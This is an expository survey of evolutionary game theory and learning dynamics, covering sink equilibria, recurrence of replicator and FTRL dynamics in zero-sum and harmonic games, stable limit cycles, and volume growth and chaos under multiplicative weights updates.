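The simplest case uses a coordination game inside a larger game. Suppose that the profile (Heads, Tails) belongs to a sink equilibrium because arrows elsewhere in the larger game lead back to it. Then (Heads, Heads) and (Tails, Tails) also belong to it, since arrows lead to them from (Heads, Tails), but (Tails, Heads) may not. Within the coordination game, the orbit along x + y = 1 runs from (Heads, Tails) to the fifty-fifty state. Any attractor that contains (Heads, Tails) must therefore contain the fifty-fifty state, which puts weight on (Tails, Heads). When (Tails, Heads) is outside the sink equilibrium, this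 refutes the stronger conjecture.

The three-player game about odd numbers leads to a counterexample to the weaker conjecture. When nobody chooses 1, every player gains by switching, but after one player switches, the number of players choosing 1 is odd and nobody gains by moving again. No path of arrows therefore leads from the profile where nobody chooses 1 to the profile where everyone does. The replicator equation nevertheless has an orbit from the first profile to the mixed equilibrium and another from the mixed equilibrium to the second profile. Biggar and Papadimitriou placed this game inside a larger one, with three, three and two strategies per player, so that the two profiles belong to different sink equilibria. An attractor that contains one of these profiles must contain the other, so the two sink equilibria can't have separate attractors.

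This construction fails with two players because an arrow path always leads from a source to a sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead linked two sink equilibria through a chain of several partly mixed rest points, choosing payoffs so that an orbit runs from each rest point to the next.

Abbadi and colleagues give a smaller example in which the span of a sink equilibrium fails to capture even orbits that start in the interior. Three players have two strategies each, so the mixed states form a cube with a pure profile at each corner. One corner has no arrows leading into it. The other seven form the only sink equilibrium, and its span is the three faces of the cube that don't touch the eighth corner.

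On the top face, player 3 plays Top and the other two play a version of Matching Pennies. Player 3's gain from switching to Bottom is −1 at two corners of this face, 0 at the third and 10 at the fourth. At the centre of the face, all four corners are equally likely, so the average gain is +2. Changing the 10 to 1 would leave every arrow in the preference graph the same, but the average gain would be −0.25. The graph records who gains from a switch but not how much, and the outcome here depends on how much.

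The next case starts with players 1 and 2 at fifty-fifty and player 3 almost certain to play Top. On the face where player 3 always plays Top, players 1 and 2 would stay put. Just off that face, they drift at a speed proportional to player 3's probability of playing Bottom, which grows like e^(2t) under the replicator equation. If that probability starts at one in a million, it reaches 1% after about 4.6 time units. Abbadi and colleagues prove, for every FTRL rule in their class, that players 1 and 2 stay close to fifty-fifty until player 3 has moved a fixed distance into the cube, however close to the face play began. The attractor that contains the seven corners isn't the span of any set of profiles.

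The centre of the top face is a local source, though a mixed one. This leaves open the converse, that every sink equilibrium whose span isn't an attractor contains a local source. Abbadi and colleagues attribute this conjecture to Biggar and Papadimitriou.

### Tests that use payoffs

Preferences are enough to determine stability when the set of profiles is a subgame, meaning that it consists of all combinations of some strategies for each player. Abbadi and colleagues show that, in a game without ties, the span of a subgame is asymptotically stable under FTRL exactly when no player can gain by leaving the subgame. They also show that if, from every profile of such a game, some sequence of profitable switches leads to a pure equilibrium, then the minimal attractors under a steep penalty are exactly the strict Nash equilibria.

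For other sets of profiles, the argument uses Φ(β, α), the sum over all players of what each would gain at the pure profile β by switching alone to their strategy in the pure profile α. The probability of α is the product of the shares of its strategies, so under the replicator equation it grows at a relative rate equal to the sum of those strategies' excess payoffs. This sum is the average of Φ(β, α) over the current probabilities of β.

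Let H be a set of profiles such that any player who leaves it alone, by switching strategy, loses payoff. If Φ(β, α) ≤ 0 for every β in H and every α outside it, then the total probability of the outside profiles falls near the span of H, and the span is an attractor. The cube example fails this condition at the corner of the top face where player 3 would gain 10. Switching towards the missing corner from there lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and leaves player 2's unchanged, so Φ = 10 − 1 + 0 = 9.

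Biggar and Papadimitriou's earlier condition for two players uses the same sum but only requires checking the two-by-two subgames in which exactly three of the four profiles belong to the sink equilibrium. In each subgame, the sum of the gains from the profile opposite the missing one must not be positive. The condition holds in all two-player zero-sum games and in Shapley's game, where the attractor is a loop of six edges. Neither condition is necessary for every attractor, and Abbadi and colleagues leave open whether a complete test using only pure profiles exists.

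Even a complete list of attractors wouldn't settle where play ends up. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game in which one player has two strategies and the other has three, and the second of those three strictly dominates the third. Every interior orbit converges to the face without the third strategy. But the arrows connect all six profiles, so the only attractor is the whole space. The face isn't an attractor because an orbit can start very close to it and, if the second strategy is even rarer than the third, drift far away before the second strategy catches up.

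## Showing that play cycles

Every attractor of the multi-population equation touches the boundary, but that doesn't tell us where orbits go. In Matching Pennies, for example, the only attractor is the whole square of mixed states, which contains every orbit. To prove that orbits keep coming back, one must show that the dynamics preserve volume and that each orbit keeps some minimum distance from the boundary. Volume is preserved in every game between separate populations. The minimum distance usually follows from a constant of motion, a quantity that doesn't change along an orbit, but only some games have a suitable one.

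### Poincaré's recurrence theorem

Henri Poincaré proved the theorem behind these results in 1890, in work on three bodies moving under gravity. If a flow preserves volume and all its orbits are bounded, then almost every orbit returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. "Almost every" means that the starting points of the exceptions have zero total volume.

To prove the theorem, consider a region of finite volume that no orbit leaves, and a small ball inside it. Let U be the set of states that start in the ball and are outside it at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The flow carries U to a different set at each of these times, and these sets don't overlap. If the sets at times 3 and 5 shared a state, some orbit that started in U would be back in U at time 2, which contradicts the definition of U. The flow preserves volume, so each set has the same volume as U. Infinitely many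 of them fit into a region of finite volume, so U has zero volume. The same argument with time steps of 2, 3, 4 and more units shows that almost every state in the ball returns to it after arbitrarily long times. Covering the region with smaller and smaller balls proves the theorem.

The theorem doesn't specify how long a return takes, and it can take a very long time. When two players have three strategies each, the four independent shares make the space four-dimensional. Shrinking a ball to a tenth of its width there cuts its volume to a ten-thousandth, compared with a tenth in one dimension. Ten thousand times as many sets can then fit into the region before two of them must overlap.

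Boundedness is essential. The coordination game preserves log-ratio volume too, but almost all its orbits run off to a pure state and never return.

### The constant of motion in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's. Suppose the game has an interior equilibrium, in which player 1 plays p and player 2 plays q, and add up the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two players from it:

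D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/xᵢ) + Σ qⱼ log(qⱼ/yⱼ).

Each log-share grows at its strategy's excess payoff, so D changes at the rate

−(p·Ay − x·Ay) − (q·Bx − y·Bx).

Because the game is zero-sum, q·Bx = −x·Aq and y·Bx = −x·Ay. The two terms in x·Ay cancel, which leaves

D' = x·Aq − p·Ay.

At an interior equilibrium, all of player 1's strategies earn the same payoff against q, and p earns player 1 that same payoff against all of player 2's strategies. Both terms therefore equal the value of the game, which is player 1's equilibrium payoff, so D' = 0.

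Every pᵢ and qⱼ is positive, so D would become infinite if any share went to zero. Since D is constant along the orbit, every share stays above some positive level, and the orbit is bounded in log-ratio coordinates. Poincaré's recurrence theorem therefore applies.

Boone and Piliouras credit Ethan Akin and Viktor Losert with the first such invariant, in a 1984 paper on zero-sum games that did not prove recurrence or periodicity. Georgios Piliouras and Jeff Shamma proved the recurrence theorem for the replicator equation in 2014 by combining the invariant with volume preservation.

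The game need not be exactly zero-sum. If we multiply player 1's payoffs by 3, player 1's divergence changes three times as fast, so the constant quantity becomes player 1's divergence plus three times player 2's. The orbits change shape but remain bounded.

### Matching Pennies in full

With p and q both fifty-fifty, D equals −½ log[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)] minus a constant, so the product

c = x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

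doesn't change. At (0.8, 0.5) it is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, and the only other states with y = 0.5 or x = 0.5 and the same product are (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8). Since y(1 − y) is at most 1/4, x(1 − x) is at least 0.16 throughout, and x never leaves the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. On the diagonal the orbit passes through (0.72, 0.72), slightly further from the centre than on the axes, and larger orbits bulge more strongly towards the corners.

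With two strategies per player, the states that share a value of c form a closed curve without rest points, so the orbit is periodic. Its period is

T = 4 ∫ dθ/√(1 − (1 − 16c) sin²θ), with θ running from 0 to π/2.

At the centre, where c = 1/16, the integrand is 1 and T = 2π, which matches the eigenvalues ±i. The period grows without limit as orbits approach the boundary, because each log-ratio has further to travel and its speed is at most 2. Each tenfold decrease in c there adds about 4.6 time units to the period.

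| Player 1's largest share of Heads | Period, ordinary payoffs | Period, logarithmic payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| just above 0.5 | 6.28 | 3.14 |
| 0.8 | 7.00 | 3.14 |
| 0.99 | 12.08 | 3.14 |
| 0.999 | 16.60 | 3.14 |

The last column is for a variant that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study, which replaces the opponent's probabilities in the payoff sum with their logarithms. In Matching Pennies, Heads then earns player 1 a payoff of v = log(y/(1 − y)), and Tails earns −v. With u = log(x/(1 − x)), the equations become u' = 2v and v' = −2u. The orbits are exact circles in the (u, v) plane, and speed is proportional to radius, so every orbit takes time π.

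Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose this as a behavioural test: a learner whose cycles slow down as they widen is adding up expected payoffs, and one whose cycles take the same time at any width is adding up log-evidence. The log-evidence variant also changes which strategies survive. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so larger payoffs count against a strategy, and strictly dominant strategies die out. As a result, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up cooperating.

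### Why averages settle when play does not

Integrating the log-ratio law from time 0 to time T and dividing by T gives

[log(xᵢ(T)/xⱼ(T)) − log(xᵢ(0)/xⱼ(0))]/T = (Aȳ)ᵢ − (Aȳ)ⱼ,

where ȳ is player 2's average mixture up to time T. On a bounded orbit the numerator on the left stays bounded, so the left side goes to zero. In the limit, all of player 1's strategies earn the same against ȳ. The same argument applies to player 2, and since every share stays above a positive level, the limits are mixtures of all strategies. They therefore form an interior equilibrium. If the game has only one, the time averages converge to it. On a periodic orbit the log-ratios return to their starting values, and the average over one lap is exactly an equilibrium.

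The error in the time average shrinks like 1/T. On the Matching Pennies orbit through (0.8, 0.5), player 1's log-ratio stays between −1.39 and 1.39, so player 2's average share of Heads over time T differs from one half by at most 0.69/T. After 70 time units, or about ten cycles, the average is within 0.01 of equilibrium, although the share still swings between 0.2 and 0.8.

The proof uses the fact that payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture. With three players, a payoff generally depends on the product of two mixtures, and the average of that product generally differs from the product of the averages.

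Low regret implies the same conclusion about averages in two-player zero-sum games, including those without an interior equilibrium. But it doesn't determine whether play settles. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) points out that convergent, recurrent and chaotic systems can all have equally low regret.

### Other learning rules

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved recurrence for every FTRL rule in two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, even when the two players use different penalties. Volume is constant in the space of score differences, so what remains is to find a constant of motion. For each player, let h*(scores) be the largest value of Σ scoreᵢxᵢ − h(x), the expression that the player maximises. The constant is

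G = Σ over players of [h*(scores) − Σ pᵢ scoreᵢ],

with p now standing for each player's own equilibrium mixture. Raising the score of strategy i slightly raises the maximum by xᵢ times as much. So G changes at the rate Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ) × payoffᵢ, added over both players, and this is the same sum that vanished for the replicator equation. With exponential weighting, G equals D plus a constant.

The orbits depend on the penalty. In Matching Pennies with the quadratic penalty, let d₁ and d₂ be the two players' score differences, Heads minus Tails. While both players mix, d₁' = 2d₂ and d₂' = −2d₁, so play moves in circles around the centre with period π. The circle through (0.9, 0.9) extends outside the square, so an orbit starting there reaches the edge, and player 1 shows Heads with certainty for about half a time unit before mixing again. Under exponential weighting, neither player ever plays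 a pure strategy, and the orbit stays smooth.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, let p and q be an equilibrium with as many strategies in use as possible. Mertikopoulos and colleagues use the result that every strategy unused in such an equilibrium does strictly worse than the value of the game. Therefore x·Aq is below the value and p·Ay is above it, so D falls. The unused strategies die out, and play approaches the face that the equilibrium strategies span. If the game's only equilibrium is pure, play converges to it.

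### A single population

The two-player theorem doesn't cover a population that plays against itself. This case corresponds to two players who start with identical mixtures, and those starting points have zero volume in the two-player game, so they could all be exceptions. For one-population games that preserve log-ratio volume, meaning those equivalent to zero-sum games, Boone and Piliouras showed that a game is recurrent if and only if it has an interior equilibrium. Without one, every interior orbit approaches the face spanned by an equilibrium that uses the most strategies. For example, defection takes over in the game of cooperators and defectors.

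The population's behavior near the face depends on where it starts. Boone and Piliouras add a fourth strategy, Fork, to Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l = 1. Fork loses 10 to each of the others. If all four strategies start at 1/4, Fork dies out and the population converges to a third each of Rock, Paper and Scissors. If the population starts at 3/16 Rock, 5/16 Paper, 1/4 Scissors and 1/4 Fork, it approaches a closed loop on the face without Fork. Fork affects the other three strategies equally, so the proportions among them follow an ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors loop from the start, but more slowly while Fork is common.

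Their recurrence theorem also holds for networks in which each player faces several others, and possibly its own population, if all these games are zero-sum.

### Harmonic games

Harmonic games can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum. In *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games*, Legacci and colleagues proved that the replicator equation has a constant of motion in these games and is recurrent. They found it surprising that volume preservation came with a constant of motion, because the two properties are normally independent. They are linked here because the flow preserves log-ratio volume in every game and Shahshahani volume in harmonic games. The ratio of the two volumes of a tiny patch therefore stays fixed as the patch moves. This ratio is the square root of the product of all players' strategy shares, so that product is constant along each trajectory. In Matching Pennies,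 the product is again x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games*, extended recurrence to every FTRL rule and to a wider class of harmonic games. In the wider definition, each strategy β of each player i has a positive weight μ, and the weighted gains from switching add up to zero at every pure profile. Under the replicator equation, the constant is then the product of all shares, each raised to the power of its weight. Its logarithm changes at the rate

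Σᵢ Σ_β μ_{iβ} [payoff of β to player i − average payoff of player i],

which is an average of the weighted sums over the pure profiles, and therefore zero.

With weights, the class includes Matching Pennies with stakes of 3 and 1, which failed the unweighted condition. A weight of 1 on player 1's strategies and 3 on player 2's makes the sum zero, and x(1 − x)[y(1 − y)]³ stays constant along each trajectory. Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic in this sense, so the theorem covers the earlier two-player results.

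### Energy

Physicists call a system Hamiltonian when its variables come in pairs, such as position and momentum, and a single function H, the energy, determines how they move. The first variable of each pair changes at the rate of the slope of H in the second, and the second changes at minus the slope of H in the first. Hofbauer's 1996 review, whose subtitle asks whether the two-population equation is a Hamiltonian system, connects this form with zero-sum games. For Matching Pennies in log-ratio coordinates, the energy is

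H = −2 log[x(1 − x)y(1 − y)].

Its slope in v is 2(2y − 1), which equals u', and its slope in u is 2(2x − 1), which equals −v'. So player 1's log-ratio u is like a position, and player 2's log-ratio v is like a momentum.

The form extends to any number of players if each pair plays its own zero-sum game and payoffs add up. Boone and Piliouras credit James Bailey and Piliouras (2019) with the link between FTRL in such networks and Hamiltonian systems. Stack all players' scores into one vector s and all their mixtures into one vector x. Then

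s' = Mx,

where M contains all the pairwise payoffs. Because each pair's game is zero-sum, M is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Each share is the slope of H = Σ h*(scores) in its own score, so s' = M∇H. The energy therefore changes at the rate x·Mx, which is zero for every antisymmetric M.

This conservation law doesn't require an interior equilibrium, but it doesn't keep orbits bounded on its own. In a game where one strategy always wins, the score differences grow without bound while H stays constant. If the game has an interior equilibrium p, then Σ pᵢ scoreᵢ, summed over all players and strategies, is also constant. Subtracting it from H gives a constant G that bounds the score differences.

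For example, three players sit in a ring, and each plays Matching Pennies with both neighbours. Player 1 wins by matching player 2, player 2 by matching player 3, and player 3 by matching player 1. Write tᵢ for player i's probability of Heads minus that of Tails. The three log-ratios then change at the rates 2(t₂ − t₃), 2(t₃ − t₁) and 2(t₁ − t₂). These rates add up to zero, so the sum of the log-ratios is constant. The product of the players' six shares is also constant. The constant sum keeps the state on a plane in log-ratio coordinates, and the constant product keeps it on a closed surface, so each orbit is a closed loop. The equilibria are the states in which all three players use the same mixture. They form a line, and the loops surround it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues plot a three-player Matching Pennies network whose orbits also circle a line of equilibria.

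### Recurrence without periodicity

A recurrent system can have orbits that never repeat, even in a plane. Boone and Piliouras construct a system whose orbits are circles around the origin, then slow the motion to a stop at one point on each circle of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on. Almost every orbit is still a complete circle, so the system is recurrent, but an orbit on one of the special circles approaches its stopping point and never returns. Recurrence is therefore not enough to show that all interior orbits are periodic in Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = l, and their proof uses D itself. Because D is a strictly convex function of the state, its level curves are simple loops around the equilibrium.

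Yin and colleagues proved that in a one-population, four-strategy game that is equivalent to a zero-sum game and has an interior equilibrium, every interior orbit that is not at rest is periodic, and nearby orbits stay near it. The interior has three dimensions, so one constant confines an orbit only to a surface. But the interior equilibria of such a game fill a line segment, and each point z on the segment gives its own constant, the divergence Σ zᵢ log(zᵢ/xᵢ). Two such constants confine the orbit to the intersection of two closed surfaces, which consists of loops. The time average over a loop lies on the segment, at a point that depends on the loop.

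Four-strategy games with interior equilibria are rare, however. The antisymmetric form of the payoff matrix must satisfy a₁₂a₃₄ − a₁₃a₂₄ + a₁₄a₂₃ = 0, and payoffs drawn at random fail this condition. It holds in one natural case, when a single population plays Matching Pennies and each individual has one instruction for each role. If an individual's instructions are (a, b), with +1 for Heads and −1 for Tails, its total payoff from playing both roles against an individual with instructions (c, d) is ad − bc.

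That formula is the disc game, which Lechon-Alonso and colleagues use as a building block. Each strategy is a point in a plane, and the payoff between two strategies is twice the signed area of the triangle their points form with the origin. The four pairs of instructions are the corners of a square, and Rock, Paper and Scissors are the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin.

In a disc game, an individual's payoff depends on the rest of the population only through the population's average point. The logarithm of each strategy's share therefore equals its starting value plus a linear function of the strategy's coordinates, plus a term common to all strategies. The two coefficients of that linear function describe the population at all later times, however many strategies there are. They form a Hamiltonian pair and so move along a curve of constant energy. The curve is closed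 if the origin lies inside the convex hull of the strategies' points, which is also the condition for an interior equilibrium. If the origin lies outside, the curve runs off to infinity and some strategies die out.

Other finite symmetric zero-sum games are sums of several disc games, each with its own pair of numbers. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues show that the resulting coupled oscillators are Poincaré recurrent. With one disc, the conserved energy confines play to a curve, so play is periodic. With two discs, which are possible with as few as five strategies, there are four numbers, and the conserved energy confines play to three dimensions. Play can then be chaotic, with orbits that start almost together separating exponentially fast.

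The state space for two players with three strategies each also has a four-dimensional interior, and chaos can occur there. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer (2002) simulated a zero-sum version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player pays the other a small amount after each tie. Some starting states led to regular orbits and others to chaotic ones. Playing each strategy a third of the time is still an equilibrium, so D is constant, and almost every orbit is recurrent, including the chaotic ones. The averages also converge. But on the chaotic orbits, small errors in the starting state make it impossible to predict what the players will do far in the future.

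### Cycles along the boundary

A different kind of cycle appears when orbits are unbounded, as in one-population Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2. The population moves around the edges, pausing near each corner. While nearly everyone plays Rock, the share playing Scissors shrinks like e^(−lT) over a stay of length T. When nearly everyone then plays Paper, Scissors grows back at rate w, so it needs about l/w times as long to take over. Each stay is therefore about twice as long as the one before.

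The time averages don't converge either. When the population leaves the Rock corner, it has spent about 4/7 of all past time there, 2/7 at Scissors and 1/7 at Paper. During the next stay, the average moves in a straight line towards Paper, until Paper has 4/7, Rock 2/7 and Scissors 1/7. The average keeps moving around a triangle whose corners are these two mixtures and the corresponding one for Scissors, and each side takes twice as long as the last. The proof that averages converge fails here because the log-ratios grow in proportion to T, so they don't tend to zero when divided by T.

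The population's average payoff is higher on this cycle than at the equilibrium. It is −1/3 at the centre and close to zero near the corners, where almost every meeting is a tie.

With several players, the cycles run through pure profiles. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) identifies which of these cycles attract an open set of mixed starting states. The method starts from best-response dynamics, a simpler rule in which each player's scores grow as if every opponent were playing only the strategy with the highest score. The scores change at constant rates until a player's highest-scoring strategy changes. One lap around a cycle multiplies the vector of scores by a fixed matrix, computable from the payoffs along the cycle.

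The cycle is stable if this matrix has a real, strictly dominant eigenvalue greater than one, and if scores in the direction of its eigenvector follow the cycle, with play spending a positive amount of time at each profile. If the scores grow with every lap, the time spent at each profile grows too.

The replicator equation has exactly the same stable cycles. When the gaps between scores are large, exponential weighting puts almost all the weight on one strategy. It still mixes strategies briefly during each switch, but this matters less and less as play stays longer at each strategy. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that the difference between the two rules' scores over one lap goes to zero as the scores grow.

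Shapley's game, the classic example, has three strategies per player, arranged in a ring. Player 1 earns 1 by choosing the same strategy as player 2, player 2 earns 1 by choosing the next strategy round the ring after player 1's, and all other payoffs are zero. The cycle has six profiles. If each stay at a profile is μ times as long as the previous one, setting the scores equal at each switch gives μ³ = μ² + 1, so μ is about 1.47 and each lap takes about ten times as long as the one before. Exactly one player earns 1 at every profile on the cycle, so their combined payoff is always 1, compared with 2/3 at the mixed equilibrium. As in Rock-Paper-Scissors with l > w, the time averages go round a polygon instead of converging.

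Cycles of four profiles, as in Matching Pennies, are the exception. Each lap returns the scores to their exact starting values, so the eigenvalue is one, and the cycle is one of infinitely many concentric orbits. The time averages on these orbits converge to the equilibrium. When a four-profile cycle is part of a larger game, play that starts near the cycle keeps following it if and only if the mixed equilibrium of its two-by-two subgame is also an equilibrium of the larger game. Otherwise, some unused strategy earns more on average over a lap, its score catches up, and play leaves the cycle.

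Biggar and Papadimitriou also found that if no arrow of the preference graph leads out of a cycle, the cycle is an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. This covers Shapley's game and a three-player game due to James Jordan, in which each player has two strategies and the cycle again has six profiles. The eigenvalue test can check other cycles in time polynomial in their length. Finding cycles to test is harder, because a cycle may pass through the same profile several times in one lap and can be arbitrarily long.

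## What happens when time moves in steps

Computers that simulate replicator dynamics, and people who revise their strategy once a round, can't follow the differential equation exactly because they use the same payoffs for a whole step before updating them. In continuous time, recurrence depends on a constant volume and a constant of motion, but the usual discrete version, the multiplicative weights update (MWU), preserves neither. Its steps make log-ratio volume grow in some games and shrink in others.

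### The volume factor of a single step

Write e for the step size and exp for the exponential function. MWU adds e times the current payoff to each strategy's score and then sets the shares in proportion to exp(score). In score space this is a straight move along the direction F that the continuous equation gives at the current state:

new scores = old scores + e × F(old scores).

In Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, the volume of a tiny box of starting scores changes in one step by the factor det(I + eJ). Here I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of F. Multiplying out the determinant gives

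det(I + eJ) = 1 + e × (sum of the diagonal of J) + e² × (second-order term) + …

A player's payoffs don't depend on the player's own mixed strategy, so the diagonal of J is zero and the first-order term in the volume change vanishes in every game. In continuous time, only that term affects volume, so volume stays constant. With finite steps, the second-order term remains, and for small steps it determines whether volume grows or shrinks. Adding up the local volume factors over a larger set gives the set's new volume only if no two states land on the same point. Cheung and Piliouras prove that this condition holds for steps below 1/4 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

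Matching Pennies needs only two coordinates, the log-odds u = log(x/(1 − x)) and v = log(y/(1 − y)). One step is

new u = u + 2e(2y − 1)

new v = v − 2e(2x − 1).

The derivative of the first increment with respect to v is 4e·y(1 − y), and that of the second with respect to u is −4e·x(1 − x). The determinant is one minus their product:

1 + 16e²·x(1 − x)y(1 − y).

Each step multiplies the area of a small patch around the equilibrium by about 1 + e². With e = 0.1, the area grows by about 1% a step and doubles in about 70 steps.

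Near the centre, the continuous orbits are circles, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside it. Each step multiplies the distance from the centre by the square root of 1 + e², so smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop it. With e = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. With e = 0.01, it takes about 628 steps and ends 3% further out.

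The same thing happens at every mixed equilibrium between two populations. The eigenvalues come in pairs, λ and −λ, and a step multiplies the corresponding deviations by 1 + eλ and 1 − eλ. The squared absolute values of these factors add up to 2 + 2e²|λ|², so unless λ is zero, at least one factor has absolute value greater than one. In continuous time, zero-sum games are the important exception to the rule that mixed equilibria are unstable, but under MWU their mixed equilibria are unstable too, whatever the step size.

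### Drift to the boundary in zero-sum games

Suppose Matching Pennies starts at (x, y) = (0.8, 0.5) with step size e = 0.1. Player 1's two options have equal payoffs, so x stays at 0.8. Player 2's log-odds fall by 0.12, which lowers y to 0.470. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y), which is constant in continuous time, drops from 0.0400 to 0.0399. This loss is small, but every later step also lowers the product.

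The general argument follows D, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an interior equilibrium added over both players. In one step, the logarithm of a share changes by e times the strategy's payoff, minus a term that makes the shares add up to one again. In a zero-sum game, the payoff terms cancel when weighted by the equilibrium mixtures, just as they do in continuous time, and the renormalising terms remain:

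change in D = log Σ xᵢ exp(e × payoff of i) + the same expression for player 2.

Because exp is convex, each logarithm is at least e times that player's average payoff, and the two averages sum to zero. So D never falls, and it rises at every interior state that isn't an equilibrium. For small steps, the rise is about e²/2 times the sum of the two players' payoff variances. In the example, the variances are 0 and 0.36, and D rises by 0.0018.

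Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, and Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved this. Cheung's version covers networks of constant-sum games with an interior equilibrium, and any constant step sizes up to 1/4. For every interior start that isn't an equilibrium and every positive threshold, there is a time after which at least one share is below the threshold at every step. Play therefore enters any region that keeps its distance from the boundary only finitely often, so it is not recurrent.

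Bailey and Piliouras also allow decreasing steps, other FTRL rules, and games without an interior equilibrium. In those games, play first approaches the smallest face that contains all the equilibria and then drifts away from the equilibria within that face. For rules that can reach a pure strategy in finite time, such as FTRL with the quadratic penalty, they prove only that play gets arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often.

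The population can approach the boundary without settling there. Cheung shows that if a two-player zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium, and that equilibrium uses every strategy, then for small enough steps the shares of at least two strategies keep swinging. Each share rises above some fixed level infinitely often and falls below every positive level infinitely often.

In Matching Pennies, once the laps are wide, each lap adds about 4e to D and takes about 4D + 5.5 time units. The drift therefore slows as D increases, and D grows like the square root of time. With e = 0.1, D is roughly 13 after 10,000 steps. By then, the rarer option's share falls to about two in a trillion at its lowest point on each lap, and a simulation that rounds this share to zero leaves the interior permanently.

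### Volume growth as a variance

Cheung and Piliouras show that in every two-player zero-sum game, the coefficient of e² is the variance of a quantity that depends on two randomly drawn strategies. Player 1's pure strategy j and player 2's pure strategy k are drawn from their current mixtures. The quantity is the payoff Aⱼₖ, minus j's average payoff against player 2's mixture y, minus player 1's average payoff when player 2 uses k. Its variance measures how much the payoff depends on the combination of choices rather than on each choice separately.

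A variance can't be negative, so for small steps volume never shrinks to leading order. In the interior, the variance is zero only if player 1's payoff is the sum of two numbers, one that depends only on player 1's choice and one that depends only on player 2's. In such a trivial game, each player has an option that is best whatever the other does.

The theorem about exponential volume growth assumes that payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the game isn't trivial, and all shares stay above some δ. The step size e must be below both 1/(32n²m²), where n and m are the numbers of strategies, and a second bound that depends on δ and the game. Volume then grows by at least a factor of 1 + (constant × δ²e²) per step. A set of large volume can't have a small diameter, so some nearby starting points must separate exponentially fast. The Lyapunov time, roughly how long a tiny difference between two starting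 points takes to double, is therefore at most of order 1/e². Cheung and Piliouras call this Lyapunov chaos.

The step-size condition seems much stricter than necessary for volume to grow. With two strategies each, it requires steps below 1/512, but in Matching Pennies the exact growth factor exceeds one at every interior state for any step size. The restriction to shares above δ matters more, because play eventually leaves every such region, and in Matching Pennies the growth factor then tends to one. Since D grows like the square root of time, the growth factors of all later steps have a finite product. Exponential growth in this game is therefore temporary, and it lasts longer when play starts closer to the centre.

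Decreasing the step size over time doesn't necessarily keep the total growth bounded. At the centre of Matching Pennies, the total growth after many steps is the product of the factors 1 + e², where e is the size of each step. If the step at time t is 1/√t, a common choice in learning theory, the product grows without limit, but if it is 1/t, the product never exceeds 3.7. The 2019 paper extends its result about leaving the interior to steps proportional to 1/√t, provided that the constant of proportionality is large enough.

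### Unavoidable and extreme states

A set of scores cannot stay indefinitely in a region where its volume grows exponentially. When payoffs are between −1 and 1, each step changes a score by at most e. After t steps, a set that began with width d fits into a box with sides d + 2et, so its volume is at most (d + 2et)^(n + m). This bound is polynomial in t, and exponential growth would eventually exceed it.

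Cheung and Piliouras (2020) build a general theorem on this comparison in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*. They call an open set of interior states uncontrollable if the coefficient of e² is above some positive number throughout it. If the step is smaller than both that number and 1/(32n²m²), a dense set of starting points in the region eventually leaves it. "Dense" means that every neighbourhood in the region contains such points, not that they make up most of its volume. The theorem applies to any two-player game, and in a non-trivial zero-sum game every region with all shares above some δ is uncontrollable. If the states an analyst counts as good all lie in such a region, play can't be relied on to stay among them.

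A second theorem concerns zero-sum games. If no two-by-two part of the game is trivial and no two payoffs in the same row or column are equal, a dense set of starting points leads to a state in which each player puts at least 1 − δ probability on a single strategy. If, in addition, no payoff equals the value of the game, play visits and leaves such states infinitely often. Payoffs drawn at random almost surely meet the first two conditions. Ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors fails the first, because Paper earns exactly 1 more than Rock against both Rock and Paper, so Cheung and Piliouras proved a similar result for it separately.

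The theorem allows only very small steps. For Matching Pennies with δ = 0.1, e must be below about 0.00000002. This limit comes from the proof, which must ensure that once one player has almost settled on a strategy, that player keeps to it long enough for the other to settle too. Simulations with ordinary steps show the same behaviour much sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Games between the extremes

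In the coordination game, the second equation has the opposite sign, and so does the second-order term. The factor is 1 − 16e²·x(1 − x)y(1 − y), so with e = 0.1 a patch at the fifty-fifty state shrinks by 1% a step. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) splits every two-player game into a zero-sum part and a common-payoff part. If A and B hold the two players' payoffs, with player 1's strategies as the rows of both, these parts are Z = (A − B)/2 and K = (A + B)/2. The coefficient of e² is the variance computed from Z minus the variance computed from K.

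| Game | Volume factor of one step | At the centre, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | 1 + 16e²·x(1 − x)y(1 − y) | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies, stakes 3 and 1 | 1 + 48e²·x(1 − x)y(1 − y) | 1.03 |
| Coordination game | 1 − 16e²·x(1 − x)y(1 − y) | 0.99 |

As before, the game with stakes of 3 and 1 splits into Matching Pennies with stakes of 2 and the coordination game. Matching Pennies contributes 4 × 16 and the coordination game subtracts 16, so the coefficient is 48 times the product of shares.

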